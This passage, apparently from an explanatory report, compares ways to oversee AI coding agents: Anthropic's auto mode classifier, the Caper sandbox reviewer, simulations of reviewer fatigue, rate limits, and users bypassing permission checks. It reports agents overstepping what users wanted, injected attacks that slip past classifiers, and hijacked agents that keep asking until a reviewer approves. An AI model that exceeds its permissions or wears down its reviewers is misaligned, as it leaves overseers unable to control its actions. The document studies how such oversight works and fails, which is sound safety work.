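Auto mode did better than people in the study with 1,053 testers. Serious unrequested harm was less common in its flagged sessions (2.4 percent) than under manual approval (6.3 percent). Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7 percent is not the miss rate in everyday use.

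Ordinary overreach may be harder to catch. An early version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests, many deliberately vague, such as asking for a clean-up of old jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped, or 81 percent. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones.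 These rates come from a stress test of an early 2026 version, so they don't apply to normal use. They also don't show that vague wording caused the misses, because auto mode missed 81 percent of the overstepping actions even when the request gave an explicit command.

More context helps if it shows what a command does. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. In 682 tasks with a hidden risk, 19.7 percent ended in harm with no approval and 14.8 percent with auto mode. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut the harm rate to 10.0 percent, and using Caper in the researchers' own software brought it to 6.7 percent.

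The gap was much larger in 102 tasks where the harm was hidden in a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 63 percent of these tasks with auto mode and 8 percent with Caper, and Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching harmless commands. Wu and colleagues ran both systems with the same OpenAI model as judge, so their figures don't measure auto mode exactly as Anthropic ships it.

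Caper takes about 3 seconds to decide. In a task that stops 36 times for approval, that adds up to less than two minutes, while waiting one minute for a person each time would take 36 minutes. But Caper can only try out actions that it can undo, which rules out sending an email or a payment.

Automated review can also move the queue to code review instead of removing it. Anthropic reports that among business customers, auto mode users ship about 25 percent more pull requests than other users. People who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode causes the increase, someone has to review the extra code. The two reviewers in the earlier example can sustain 129 requests a day, and their limit is 110. A 25 percent increase would raise that 110 to about 137, which is more than they can sustain.

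### How many requests should people see?

Two simulations suggest that people should review some actions but not all of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a model gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score, and actions above a chosen score go to a simulated reviewer. Most of the actions are deliberately hard to judge, and 83 of them are ones that should not run without approval. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action falls with the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

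r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one drops by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th. When the reviewer gets more actions, fewer dangerous ones skip review, but the reviewer misses more of those that arrive late. The safest share of actions to send was between 64 and 72 percent, depending on C.

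In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated ten-task sessions in which an attacker tries to misuse an agent that handles things like payments and messages. Each prompt makes the simulated user more likely to approve the next one. They compared asking the user about everything, about nothing, and only about amounts of money and new payees.

| People decide on | Dangerous actions that get through, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (C = 25) | Successful attacks, Kodathala and colleagues |
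|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57% | 35% |
| A selection | 42% | 31% |
| Nothing | 100% | 62% |

The two simulations rank the options the same way, but both use assumed fatigue curves instead of ones measured in people. In the first, the advantage of sending fewer actions follows from the assumed curve. In the second, the ranking changes with the fatigue settings, so the small gap between 35 and 31 percent means little. The more informative result is that 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the user was never asked about. Asking less often helps only if the remaining questions cover the actions that matter.

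The first curve also gives a reason to slow agents down, but the simulation could not test it because its reviewer's attention never recovers. If the 125 actions came in five batches of 25, with breaks that fully restored attention, the simulated reviewer would catch every dangerous action without skipping any reviews. Real people would gain much less from breaks, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

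### The case for slower agents

Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues for slowing agents even if no queue forms. People also make mistakes in code, but one person can add only so many in a day and usually fixes them once they become painful. Agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours and keep repeating the same errors. The agents' owners may not notice these errors until a new feature no longer fits or a release deletes users' data.

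Zechner also expects the errors to compound. As a program grows, an agent finds a smaller share of the code relevant to its task, so it duplicates or contradicts existing code. This makes the program larger and the next search harder.

A simple calculation shows why pace would matter. If each change adds f flaws on average, agents make N changes a day, and people find and fix R flaws a day, the number of flaws stops growing only when:

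f · N ≤ R

Suppose one change in ten has a flaw and the team can repair three flaws a day. It can then accept 30 changes a day. At 60, it falls behind by three flaws a day. If the unrepaired flaws then raise the error rate to one in five, the team can no longer keep up with 30 changes a day and has to drop to 15. These numbers are invented, and Zechner's evidence that software is getting worse is anecdotal.

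Slowing the agents doesn't reduce the number of flaws per change, so it helps only if people use the time to read and repair the code. This is why Zechner advises capping each day's generated code at the amount you can review. He would also write the most important parts, such as a program's architecture, by hand. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, agrees that speed is dangerous but is not convinced that writing by hand is the best answer.

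Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the code is good, so it does not solve this problem. Its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project folder. *The Final Bottleneck* describes a growing number of programmers who no longer know what is in their own code. Removing more approval prompts would give them fewer occasions to look at it.

Limits also protect reviewers from a hijacked agent that keeps asking until someone gives in. In the simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack always worked without limits. It worked 45 to 60 percent of the time when the system capped both requests per minute and requests waiting, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The limits reduce the number of attempts, but a reviewer can still wrongly approve one of those that remain.

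### When users remove the gate

Slowing agents causes delays and lost work. In the example at the start of this section, 96 of the day's 240 requests never got a decision because of the limit. Users who find approval too slow can also switch it off.

Many users already let agents run some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing this for some shell commands by June 2026. Five percent of users allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed something nearly equivalent, such as running any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

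Reviewers can't catch harmful requests in sessions that skip review. If they caught 75 percent of the harmful requests in reviewed sessions but a quarter of all sessions skipped review, they would catch 56 percent overall, assuming harm is equally common in both kinds of session. Anthropic's figures don't show why people bypass the checks, but repeated prompts are a likely reason. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. A rate limit would add waiting without reducing the number of prompts in each task, so it would probably not make bypassing any less tempting.

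### Choosing between them

| Situation | Suitable remedy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Routine commands in a local project | Sandbox and automated review | Most are harmless, and the damage stays contained |
| A long task with a clear goal | Plan approval, then automated review | People judge the goal, software checks the steps |
| Live systems and messages to other people | A person approves each action | Mistakes are hard to undo |
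| Finished code | Limit on requests waiting for review | People have to understand and maintain it |
| Reviewers who hurry after a burst | Temporary rate limit | They need time to finish the repairs |
| An agent that keeps asking after refusals | Limit on that agent | More attempts give it more chances |

Some users already divide their work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. The engineer at Nuro does the same before an agent posts comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

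Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Restricting access this way is the safest choice where the work allows it, because it doesn't rely on a person or a model to recognise a bad command.

An organisation can also do both, first reducing the number of requests and then limiting the rate of those that remain. It has to recalculate the limit after the reduction, because the remaining requests are usually harder. Suppose half of the requests in the earlier example take 1 minute of human time and half take 10.2 minutes, which gives the same average of 5.6. If software settles the easy half, the number of requests falls by 50 percent but the work falls by only 9 percent. The two reviewers could then handle about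 60 requests a day at 85 percent load, and the old limit of 110 would let through more than they could review.
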